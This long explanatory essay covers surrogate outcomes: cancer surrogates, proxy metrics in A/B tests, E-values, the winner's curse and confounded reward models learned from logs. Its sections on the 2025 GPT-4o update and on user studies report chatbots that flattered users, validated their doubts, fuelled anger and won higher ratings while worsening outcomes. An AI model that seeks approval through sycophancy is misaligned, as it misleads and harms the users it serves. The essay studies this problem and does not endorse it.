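Buyse and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the true outcome. Any set of patient records can establish it. Trial-level surrogacy means that the treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. Testing it requires a collection of randomised trials that measured both, with each trial's pair of effects serving as one data point. The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that is explained by effects on the surrogate. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

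Some women with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, and the surgeon sometimes then finds no tumour left, which is called a complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, the hazard of recurrence, other serious events or death was 0.44 times as high in women with a complete response as in women without one. This is excellent evidence about individual patients. But the trial-level R² was 0.03, so how much a drug raised the rate of complete response barely predicted how much it improved the longer-term outcome.

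Confounding is one explanation, since a less dangerous tumour is both easier to eliminate and less likely to return. Doctors may also react to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment after surgery to women whose tumours remain, which would let the women on the less effective drug catch up.

| Surrogate and setting | Trials | Trial-level R² (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response before surgery, breast cancer | 12 | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.25) |
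| Time to recurrence or death after surgery, HER2-positive breast cancer | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Time to progression or death, advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
| The same, later analysis | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

The true outcome is overall survival in every row but the first. Researchers keep looking for surrogates because a good one could halve the wait for results. In the second row, it takes about six years for 20% of patients to have their cancer return or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die.

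The colorectal rows are more worrying. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the link weakened as doctors gained more drugs to use once a cancer had progressed. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* describes the standard of Germany's health-technology institute, under which a surrogate is highly reliable if the lower end of the interval for R² is at least about 0.72. Of the four results in the table, only the earlier colorectal one meets this standard, and it later fell by half.

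### How well do cancer surrogates predict survival?

Recent surveys find that some surrogates are much more reliable than others. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* gathered 39 evaluations of surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. The median R² was 0.92 for disease-free survival (time to recurrence or death), 0.55 for progression-free survival (time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) and 0.33 for tumour shrinkage. In recent immunotherapy trials for stomach and gullet cancers, progression-free survival had a similar R² of roughly 0.5.

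A stand-in outcome measured later is not necessarily more reliable. PFS2 is the time until the cancer progresses a second time, on the next treatment, or the patient dies. In 15 breast cancer trials, *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* found an R² of 0.51 between PFS2 and overall survival. The R² was 0.31 when the analysts compared PFS2 as first reported with survival after long follow-up, which is closer to how a regulator would use it. Only nine trials allowed that comparison, and the result is compatible with no relationship.

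Regulators still rely on surrogates. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 US approvals of adult cancer drugs between 2006 and 2025. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. The FDA tested surrogates against overall survival in 15 analyses, and only one found a strong correlation. In another review, only 14% of surrogate-based cancer drug approvals led to a demonstrated improvement in survival.

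The 14% overstates the failure, because deaths are fewer and come later than recurrences, so a trial can easily detect an effect on the surrogate and miss a real effect on survival. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials, and the trials detected the effect on the surrogate 76% of the time and the effect on deaths 37% of the time. So a single trial that improves the surrogate but shows no effect on mortality doesn't prove that the surrogate is invalid. This caveat doesn't apply to CAST, which found clear harm.

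### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations), newer data, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual reviews. It scored well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. A small number of users received the model in an A/B test, and their thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers and use of the product suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. OpenAI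 had discussed that risk for some time, but its release process did not test for it.

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' impressions and its users' approval, and it went with the users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

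Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the randomisation failed, so if users in the test liked the new model more, the new model was probably the reason. But the test measured approval, so any harm that users approved of would have looked like a success. Flecainide would also have looked successful in a trial that counted only extra heartbeats. Both the new reward and the A/B test used thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to please people without helping them would have scored well on both.

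The evidence doesn't support blaming the thumbs signal alone. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse. The company could separate these causes by training a model with each combination of changes (eight models for three changes), but it has reported no such experiment. It also hasn't published a measure of harm to users. People judged the update by reading what the model wrote, which was reason enough to withdraw it but is much weaker evidence than a count of deaths.

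In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Its fuller account added tests for sycophancy and a commitment to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These additions address the problem more directly, because long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval and will expose flattery only if people come to regret having been flattered.

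### Checking quick metrics against slow ones

Web companies have long had to guess slow outcomes from quick ones. A typical A/B test lasts between three days and three months, but the company wants to know whether people will still be using the product in six months. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, so they can attempt the trial-level test that cancer researchers use, with past experiments in place of trials.

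Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. They thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Their exceptions included changes to the quality of content, as in these experiments:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
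| Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and other poor content | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | 0.5% less watch time after three weeks | More watch time after three months |

Each experiment compared something immediately appealing with something better. Flattery has the same immediate appeal, so the general rarity of reversals should give a chatbot company little reassurance. The experts also acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce, and that companies stop tests with dramatic early results, so few of those tests produce long-run data.

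The most detailed public check comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of each test to predict the effect over 63 days. The prediction and the 63-day result agreed on statistical significance in about 95% of 1,098 comparisons. That figure makes the method look better than it is, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right 79% of the time. The first 14 days also count towards the 63-day average, which makes agreement more likely.

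The figures for changes worth launching are more useful. Of the changes that looked successful in the early data, 79% also succeeded over the full period, and none proved significantly harmful. Of all the changes that succeeded over the full period, 65% had looked successful in the early data.

A larger experiment can make a surrogate more dangerous. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) simulates a company that launches every change that significantly improves a quickly measured metric. With more users in each test, the company launched more changes that had no effect on the outcome it cared about, because a big test detects even tiny effects on the quick metric. Chou proposes using a weighted average of the two measures, with more weight on the real outcome as tests grow. In one Netflix programme, where clicks stood in for plays, clicks got 52% of the weight at about five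 million users per group and about 10% at 25 million.

Sigerson and colleagues prefer surrogates that companies derived from experiments over those derived from observational data. Active users click more and stay longer, partly because they have more free time, which confounds the link between clicks and staying. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, observational methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its direction wrong.

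Even a surrogate built from experiments works only for changes like those tested. One expert at the workshop gave the example of a company that finds that day-7 activity predicts day-60 activity. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise day-7 activity without necessarily affecting day-60 activity. Training a model against a reward risks the same problem, over-optimisation, on a larger scale.

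All these companies were predicting later use of the product. Later use is a reasonable goal for a business, but a chatbot that makes people dependent on it would score very well on that measure.

### Does approval of a chatbot track benefit?

A trial-level test of whether approval tracks benefit would need many randomised changes to a chatbot, with both outcomes measured for each change. The closest research compares flattering chatbots with blunter ones. Researchers chose that comparison because they already suspected approval would mislead there, so the results can show that it sometimes misleads but not how often.

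*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Random assignment to the sycophantic model raised approval but worsened the outcome, the same pattern as in CAST, although willingness to repair a relationship is itself a surrogate for repairing it.

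In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say it had understood them best. But they were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice, so a developer who asked users which chatbot gave the most useful advice, rather than which they wanted to continue with, would have got a different signal.

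Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to one of four versions of a model that differed only in their instructions. One was told to put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. Users who discussed policy questions rated the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and the ordinary one 4.41. They rated the ordinary and sycophantic versions about the same, so satisfaction ratings did not reflect the drop from 60% to 9% in the simulated test.

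A second group used the models for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final emails did not differ clearly between versions. Naveed and Fain caution that their instructions changed the models' tone as well as their agreeableness. Users may have objected to the accurate version's tone, which a developer could fix without reducing its accuracy.

Evidence from ordinary use supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up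 more often than average. But for some kinds of harm, ratings were below average in conversations where the harm seemed already to have happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have come too early to reflect that regret. These data are observational, and the people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

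## Are small effects less trustworthy than large ones?

It seems sensible to distrust small effects and believe large ones. A slight difference between two groups of patients can make a useless drug look 10% better than no treatment, but only a very large difference can make it look five times better. Anyone can also see the size of an effect at once, whereas testing a surrogate properly takes a collection of trials.

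### How strong would the confounding have to be?

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, put numbers on this argument. A confounder's power to mislead depends on how unevenly it is spread between the treated and the untreated, and on how much it changes the risk of the outcome. With the imaginary drug that seemed to halve deaths, health-conscious people made up 80% of users and 20% of non-users, a ratio of 4. The other participants were three times as likely to die. The most that such a confounder can distort a risk ratio is a factor of

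B = (4 × 3) / (4 + 3 − 1) = 2.

A confounder of this strength can therefore make a useless drug appear to cut deaths by at most half. The drug's apparent risk ratio of 0.54 was close to that limit.

Analysts seldom know either number for a confounder that nobody recorded. The E-value gets round this by working backwards. It is the strength that both associations would need, if they were equally strong, for confounding alone to produce the observed risk ratio (RR). Putting E in place of both the 4 and the 3 gives

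E² / (2E − 1) = RR, and therefore E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first divides 1 by it. The cohort studies of vitamin D levels found a risk ratio for death of 0.69, which becomes 1.45, so the E-value is 1.45 + √(1.45 × 0.45), or about 2.3. Poor health could explain the whole result if it were 2.3 times as common among people with low vitamin D and made people 2.3 times as likely to die. If one of these associations were weaker, the other would have to be stronger. The ratio of 0.33 for semaglutide compared with insulin becomes 3.03, which gives an E-value of about 5.5, so a confounder would have to be far stronger to explain that result.

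A bigger study does not make the E-value grow without limit. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. Breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a narrow confidence interval (0.71 to 0.91). Women who had breastfed for six to twelve months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a wider interval (0.3 to 0.8). The evidence for an association is stronger for leukaemia, but the E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer. Similarly, a chatbot company with millions of logged messages could measure a 5% rise in copying very precisely, but the E-value would still be 1.3.

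### What the E-value leaves out

The E-value is a statement about what confounding could do. A confounder of that strength might do much less, especially if it is rare. The number also depends on what the analysts have already adjusted for, and it doesn't cover selection bias, poor measurement or the habit of publishing only the striking results. Applying the formula to findings from earlier sections shows how much this matters:

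| Finding | Ratio | E-value | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones and stroke, nurses | 1.45 | 2.3 | The trial agreed (1.41) |
| Vitamin D levels and death | 0.69 | 2.3 | Trials of supplements found 0.98 |
| Hormones and heart disease, nurses | 0.61 | 2.7 | The trial found 1.24 |
| Taking a placebo faithfully and death | 0.54 | 3.1 | The pills did nothing |
| Flu vaccine and death, before flu season | 0.39 | 4.6 | There was no flu to prevent |
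| Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease | 0.33 | 5.5 | No benefit in people who already had it |

The one finding that a trial confirmed has one of the lowest E-values, and two results that cannot be real effects have higher ones. These cases show that a high E-value offers little protection against a false result, but they are memorable cases and not a fair sample, so they don't prove that the E-value is useless. The main fault in the hormone studies seems to have been that they missed the first year of treatment, which an E-value doesn't address.

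John Ioannidis and colleagues argued that dozens of modest confounders could together explain away a result even when its E-value is high. Sander Greenland argued that a low E-value can overstate how vulnerable a result is, because unrecorded confounders often overlap with recorded ones such as age, and adjusting for age then removes part of their effect.

Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, showed that both objections can be right. They used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to examine whether anti-inflammatory painkillers were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. For the exercise, they assumed that 14 recorded traits were the only confounders, which made the true ratio 1.15. Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.24, only 7% too high, with an E-value of 1.8. But the combined strengths of the 14 traits, measured the way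 the formula requires, were about 10 and 261, because the formula compares the most extreme combinations of traits, which very few patients have. An analyst considering one confounder at a time might therefore wrongly find 1.8 reassuring, while one who knew the true strengths would wrongly expect enormous bias.

In practice, researchers' judgments about confounding don't seem to depend on the E-value. Sjölander and Greenland cite a review of 87 papers in which the median E-value was 1.82 where the researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results, and 1.88 where they thought it was likely.

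VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse the E-value. They set no cut-off and recommend comparing it with the strength of the confounders a study recorded. *How to report E-values for meta-analyses* describes a similar preliminary proposal from the GRADE group, which writes widely used rules for grading medical evidence. VanderWeele and Mathur think the E-value is most helpful when at most one known confounder is missing. When several important ones are missing, they say, even a large E-value is not much evidence. Chatbot logs usually lack several important confounders, including the user's purpose, mood and habit of tapping hearts.

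### Do large effects hold up?

GRADE lets reviewers trust large effects somewhat more than small ones. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low. Reviewers may then raise a sound observational finding by one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and by two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. As with the E-value, the reasoning is that confounders strong enough to produce such ratios are unlikely. The paper's example is sudden infant death, where the odds were 4.46 times as high among babies who slept on their fronts as among those who slept on their backs.

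This rule would have done fairly well on the famous reversals. The findings on hormones and heart disease (0.61) and on vitamin E (0.66) were both too weak to qualify. The sevenfold difference in lung cancer between men who ate little carotene and men who ate a lot was large enough, but it came from 33 cases, too few for the precision the rule also requires. The flu vaccine's impossible 0.39 would pass on both size and precision, so a reviewer would reject it only after spotting the bias some other way.

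Large effects in randomised trials tend to shrink too, although confounding can't be the reason. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* searched 85,002 comparisons in a database of systematic reviews for trials with a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5. In a sample, 90% of the very large effects in first trials became smaller once the reviewers added other trials, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Of the very large effects found in later trials, 98% shrank. Most of these trials were small, with a median of 18 events or fewer. Only one treatment in the whole database, a form of artificial oxygenation for newborns with severe breathing failure, had a large, well-supported reduction in deaths.

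Precision helps separate the effects that last from those that don't. *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker* found 44 very large effects that a much larger trial had later tested. The later result was closer to no effect in 43 of them, and in 19 it was not a significant effect in the same direction. When the first trial's p-value was below 0.001, the later trial confirmed the effect in 19 of 21 cases, compared with 6 of the other 23. Small trials of COVID-19 treatments also exaggerated effects. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* puts the ratio of their results to those of large trials at 0.85, where a ratio below 1 indicates exaggeration, and at 0.81 for small trials published before the first large one.

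All of this concerns trials, where the errors come mostly from chance and poor conduct. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the rule, which would take many pairs of observational studies and trials and check whether the pairs with higher E-values agreed more often. The closest is a simulation in *Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification* (Barrette, Higuera and Wherry, 2024), where unrecorded confounders exaggerated a true risk ratio of 1.07. The E-value rose with the bias because its formula uses the biased ratio as input. If the confounding had worked against the treatment, the E-value would have been too low instead.

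### The winner's curse

The general explanation for the shrinking is that the largest of many noisy estimates is usually too large, because good luck helped to put it first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it is easiest to see in an auction. When several companies bid for an oil field, each relies on an uncertain estimate of the oil, and the company that overestimates it most is likely to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports that in a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million.

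Suppose a developer measures how 100 features of an answer affect copying, and chance throws each estimate off by about one percentage point. If no feature has any effect, the best one will still appear to add 2.5 points on average. If the real effects also vary by about a point, the best will appear to add 3.5 points, and about half of that will be real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula, for systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best:

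average exaggeration = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here h² is the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences (one half in the example), σ is the spread of the estimates (1.4 points), and κ is how many spreads above the average the best estimate in the group typically falls (2.5 for a group of 100). Keeping every change that looks positive has the same flaw. If a change does one point of harm and chance throws the measurement off by about a point, the change will look beneficial 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to add half a point on average.

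The developer may still have picked the right feature. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the error in the winner's estimate from the loss caused by choosing the wrong option. That loss is zero whenever the best option wins, even if its score is inflated. Measuring the winner again on fresh data corrects the inflation, and more data reduces noise, though not confounding. But *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with randomly assigned data and a model that is accurate on average, in which the treatment the model recommends has no effect. The model makes a few large errors where data are sparse, and searching for the best treatment selects those errors.

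### Small margins and disagreeing reward models

In a reward model, the equivalent of effect size is the margin, the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 0.1 points means that about 52% of people should prefer the higher-scoring response. If that is right, a single recorded choice will favour the other response about 48% of the time, so labels on near-ties are almost random.

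Weak confounding can also reverse a small margin. Suppose a reward model has wrongly learned to add 0.3 points for a cheerful sign-off. If the better of two answers would otherwise lead by 0.2 points and only the worse one has the sign-off, the worse one wins. A lead of 2 points would survive. The E-value rests on the same reasoning, which is a good argument for treating small margins as ties. But a small margin may be accurate, because people may really be split between the two answers.

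Developers can look for noise more directly by training several reward models on different samples of the data and comparing their scores. If three models score one answer higher and two score the other higher, the data probably aren't enough to tell which is better. A single model may overrate some answers by chance, and the highest-scoring answer in a long list is likely to be one of them.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested that kind of choice. It used 14 scoring methods (reward models, plus a simple baseline based on length) to pick the best of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. In 30 of 70 tests across five sets of questions, the scoring method did worse than always taking the answer at the same position in the list, such as the seventh, with the best position chosen in hindsight. Choosing in hindsight inflates that rule's accuracy through the winner's curse, by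 up to four or five points with about 500 questions. Still, the order of the answers carries no information about their quality, so a good reward model should beat the rule easily.

### When every model makes the same mistake

Suppose the people who compared answers tended to prefer longer ones, and a reward model learned to add a point for every 100 words. An answer that is 300 words longer then scores 3 points higher, and the model predicts a 95% chance that people will prefer it, even if the extra words only repeat the rest. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would make the estimate of this length bonus more precise, and five reward models trained on those comparisons would give similar scores. The longer answer would be no better, despite its large margin and the small disagreement between models.

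Even if scores rose with every step up in length, that wouldn't prove that length itself raises scores either. Guyatt and colleagues describe studies in which people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and people who smoked more also drank more coffee. In ordinary comparisons, length and useful content also rise together.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, separate length from content by changing one at a time. They take a pair of answers and produce longer and shorter versions of each that keep the same meaning, for instance by adding filler or cutting repetition. A classifier checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the reward model's ranking reverses in more than half of the new comparisons, they flag the original pair as biased by length. The clearest sign of this bias is a longer answer that wins, then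 loses after an editor trims it without removing any content. Other reversals are harder to interpret, because padding can make an answer worse to read and a lower score may be deserved. The test also requires someone to suspect length in the first place, before they can vary it while holding the content fixed.

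## Can a reward learned from logs be corrected?

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove a suspected bias, such as a bonus for length, from a reward learned from logs, and they report large improvements for most of them. But nearly all of those improvements come from simulations in which the researchers had added the bias themselves.

### A greeting that collected votes

On Academia Stack Exchange, a site for questions about university life, questions and answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Page views rise and fall with the scores. This is probably because more people visit early in the week.

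Loghmani used this pattern to show what an uncorrected log can do. Every answer posted on a Monday got the words "Happy Monday!" at the start. The greeting adds nothing to an answer, but it marks the ones that more people saw. A small language model then learned from the answers in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate them. In the second, direct preference optimisation trained it towards the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question. Each version of the model answered 3,000 new questions:

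| Model | Answers with "Happy" | Answers with "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After imitation | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After preference training | 21.2% | 11.8% |

The 13.7% is about one in seven, which is what a faithful imitator should produce. Preference training then raised it by more than half.

Among the training pairs with exactly one Monday answer, the Monday answer won 958 votes and lost 887, or 52% to 48%. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A statistician might have dismissed such a small bias, but an obvious change in the model's habits followed.

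Preference training can exaggerate a habit for reasons unrelated to the votes, and "Happy" rose much more than "Monday" did, so the model may partly have learned to favor cheerful openings. Repeating the experiment with "Happy Friday!" would add a useful control. If that greeting became rarer, the votes would be the obvious explanation.

A developer who knew about the weekday effect could compare answers posted on the same day. Correction is harder when nobody knows what to hold constant, or when holding it constant isn't enough.

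### Headlines with a known winner

A log alone isn't enough to measure how much confounding has distorted a reward learned from it, because it doesn't contain the true causal effects. The media site Upworthy ran more than 32,000 A/B tests of headlines and images, so for many pairs of headlines we know which one caused more clicks and can check a learned reward against that result.

Loghmani turned these experiments into an imitation log by keeping one headline at random from each test, as if the site had published only that one. Some models were trained on the full experiments to predict which of two headlines had won. Others were trained on the imitation log to predict each headline's click rate. Both kinds then picked the winners in A/B tests not used in training. On AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of winners from losers, the largest model scored 0.82 after training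 on the experiments and 0.74 after training on the log.

The test pairs came from randomised experiments, so the score of 0.74 is good evidence that logs contain information about cause and effect. But the gap between the two scores doesn't measure confounding, because the imitation log held only about 26% as many training headlines and the two kinds of model learned different tasks.

The log was also less confounded than a real one. An editor who publishes a single headline picks it for a reason, much as a doctor picks a drug for a patient. Here the choice was random, so the only remaining confounding came from differences between stories and between months. Some months had far more clicks than others, regardless of the headlines.

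Even this mild confounding kept the usual tuning method from finding the best setting. Developers often use regularisation, a penalty that discourages a model from relying heavily on any one pattern, and choose its strength by checking which setting best predicts data the model hasn't seen. The model best predicted unseen data from the log with a penalty of 18,000, but it picked the most A/B winners with a penalty of 50,000. The unseen data had the same monthly swings as the training data, so a model that learned them scored better on it. With the stronger penalty, the model followed the swings less closely and judged headlines better.

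A reward model can therefore pass the standard test of predicting new data from the same log because it has learned the confounding. Only the experiments showed that 50,000 was the better choice.

### Subtracting the confounder

Loghmani proposes a correction called DeconfoundLM. It assumes that each recorded outcome is a sum:

outcome = effect of the text + effect of the confounder + noise.

The developer estimates the confounder's effect, subtracts it from every recorded outcome, and trains the reward model on the remainder. For the Airbnb titles, the developer would estimate how much price affects bookings and subtract that amount from each listing's bookings before assessing which words help.

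Estimating the confounder's effect is the difficult part. Cheap listings have different titles from expensive ones, so a simple comparison of their bookings mixes the effect of the price with the effect of the words. Economists often handle this kind of problem with an instrumental variable, or instrument, which shifts the variable of interest, affects the outcome only through that variable, and shares no common cause with the outcome.

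The invitation in the Illinois wellness trial was an instrument. The researchers issued it at random, it changed who took part, and it could hardly have changed anyone's medical bills in any other way. The simplest estimate is a ratio:

effect of the variable = effect of the instrument on the outcome / effect of the instrument on the variable.

Of the invited employees, 56% took part, and nobody else did. If monthly spending had been $28 higher among the invited, the estimated effect of taking part would have been 28 / 0.56, or $50 a month.

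To test the correction, Loghmani took real sports articles and invented the clicks. The quality of a headline was its sentiment, meaning how positive the wording was, and the formula for clicks was

clicks = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise.

Popularity stands for how many people follow the team in the story. In the easier version of the simulation, it depends only on chance and the team's region, which counts as 1 for the West Coast, 2 for the central states and 3 for the East Coast. In the harder version, sad news also draws a crowd:

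popularity = region − 10.5 × sentiment + noise.

Putting the second formula into the first shows why naive training fails. The slope on sentiment becomes 1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05, so

clicks = 0.1 × region − 0.05 × sentiment + noise.

Positive headlines get slightly fewer clicks in these data, even though positivity increases clicks in the simulation. Training a reward model on the raw clicks would encourage it to favour East Coast teams but not positive headlines.

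The paper doesn't name its instrument, but region is the only variable in the simulation that fits. Moving from a West Coast team to an East Coast team raises popularity by 2 and clicks by 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 2 gives 0.1, the true effect of popularity on clicks. Subtracting 0.1 × popularity from each click score leaves only sentiment and noise.

| Reward used to train the headline writer | Average sentiment, easier version | Average sentiment, harder version |
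|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| Raw clicks | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Raw clicks, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| Clicks corrected with the instrument | 0.842 | 0.850 |
| True sentiment | 0.917 | 0.917 |

In the harder version, the model trained on raw clicks also mentioned East Coast teams in about 1,120 of 3,000 headlines, compared with 490 for the corrected one.

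The third row is a reason for caution because giving a model the confounder as an extra input is close to how medical researchers adjust for age or smoking. This worked in the easier version but barely helped in the harder one, where popularity and sentiment rise and fall almost together. The model had little information to separate their effects and probably attributed both to popularity.

The test favored DeconfoundLM because its creator built the data to have the additive form the method assumes, recorded the confounder perfectly and supplied a valid instrument. It is hard to think of an instrument for a confounder such as a chatbot user's mood. The figure of 10.5 is also close to 10, the value at which the confounding exactly hides the benefit. A later version of Loghmani's paper reports that DeconfoundLM scored over 16% higher than ODIN, a method that tries to keep a feature such as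 length out of the reward, but that comparison was also a simulation.

Log data also cannot show, in any amount, whether popularity should be subtracted. In the scenario behind the simulation, sad events cause both the gloomy headlines and the large audiences, so popularity is a confounder and should be removed. If the gloomy wording itself attracted the audiences, the log would look the same, but the raw clicks would be right, because a more cheerful headline really would lose a few readers. The correction would then subtract a real effect of the text, so a developer has to know which explanation is true before deciding what to subtract.

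Loghmani faced this problem with the Upworthy data. The months with more clicks might have had better editors, so the paper tests the correction on invented data instead. But the A/B tests could have helped settle the question. Someone could correct the imitation log for the month, retrain the model and see whether it picks more A/B test winners.

### Can copies alone reveal satisfaction?

Subtracting a confounder does nothing about users who were satisfied and left no trace. Wang and colleagues, whose formula treats a recorded copy as satisfaction multiplied by the inclination to copy, propose a method for this problem called ImplicitRM. It starts by dividing answers into four groups:

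| | User inclined to copy | User not inclined to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copied | Not copied |
| Dissatisfied | Not copied | Not copied |

The log identifies only the first group. The method estimates how likely an uncopied answer is to belong to each of the other three, and it improves its estimates in a loop:

1. Two small networks read the prompt and the answer. One estimates the probability that the user was satisfied (s), and the other the probability that the user was inclined to copy (w).
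2. The method works out the group probabilities for each uncopied answer. If s is 0.8 and w is 0.5, users should leave 60% of such answers uncopied, and the chance that an uncopied answer satisfied the user is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.6, or two-thirds.
3. The first network trains on these probabilities as if they were labels. A copied answer counts as fully satisfactory, and an uncopied one as two-thirds satisfactory and one-third not. The second network trains in the same way on the inclination to copy.
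4. The networks make new estimates, and the loop begins again.

In symbols, the loss for the satisfaction network on each answer is

loss = −q log s − (1 − q) log(1 − s),

where q is 1 for a copied answer and s(1 − w) / (1 − sw) for an uncopied one. Wang and colleagues prove that this objective is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct. On average, it then equals the loss a developer would compute if the log recorded satisfaction directly. But the method calculates the group probabilities from s and w, the two quantities it is trying to learn, so the proof assumes much of what a developer would want to establish.

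Suppose again that 80% of users are satisfied and half of the satisfied users copy the answer, but the networks start with these numbers swapped, at s = 0.5 and w = 0.8. Both pairs predict a copying rate of 40%. The method calculates the probability that an uncopied answer satisfied the user as 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or one in six. The average label in the next round is therefore 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, the same as the starting value of s, so s stays at 0.5 however many copies the log contains.

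The same thing happens with any pair of values whose product matches the copying rate:

sw + (1 − sw) × s(1 − w) / (1 − sw) = sw + s − sw = s.

Even with this method, we can't infer satisfaction from copies alone. The equations treat the two networks identically, so the one labelled "satisfaction" could learn the inclination to copy while the other learns satisfaction. Wang and colleagues assume that satisfaction and the inclination to copy are independent for a given prompt and answer, but that assumption doesn't determine which network learns which.

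A reward learned from logs could be corrected under a stronger assumption, that the inclination to copy depends only on the topic. Any difference in copying between two answers on the same topic would then reflect satisfaction. The assumption may be roughly true when the answers have the same format. It fails for the user who needed help with her sister's wedding, because users are more inclined to copy a drafted message than a conversation.

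ImplicitRM nevertheless did well in its tests. On UltraFeedback, a collection of answers scored by GPT-4, naive training, which treats every uncopied answer as bad, reached an R² of 0.15 against the true labels. The best of 14 rival methods reached 0.48, and ImplicitRM 0.52. On two other datasets, ImplicitRM raised R² from 0.12 to 0.31 and from 0.55 to 0.79.

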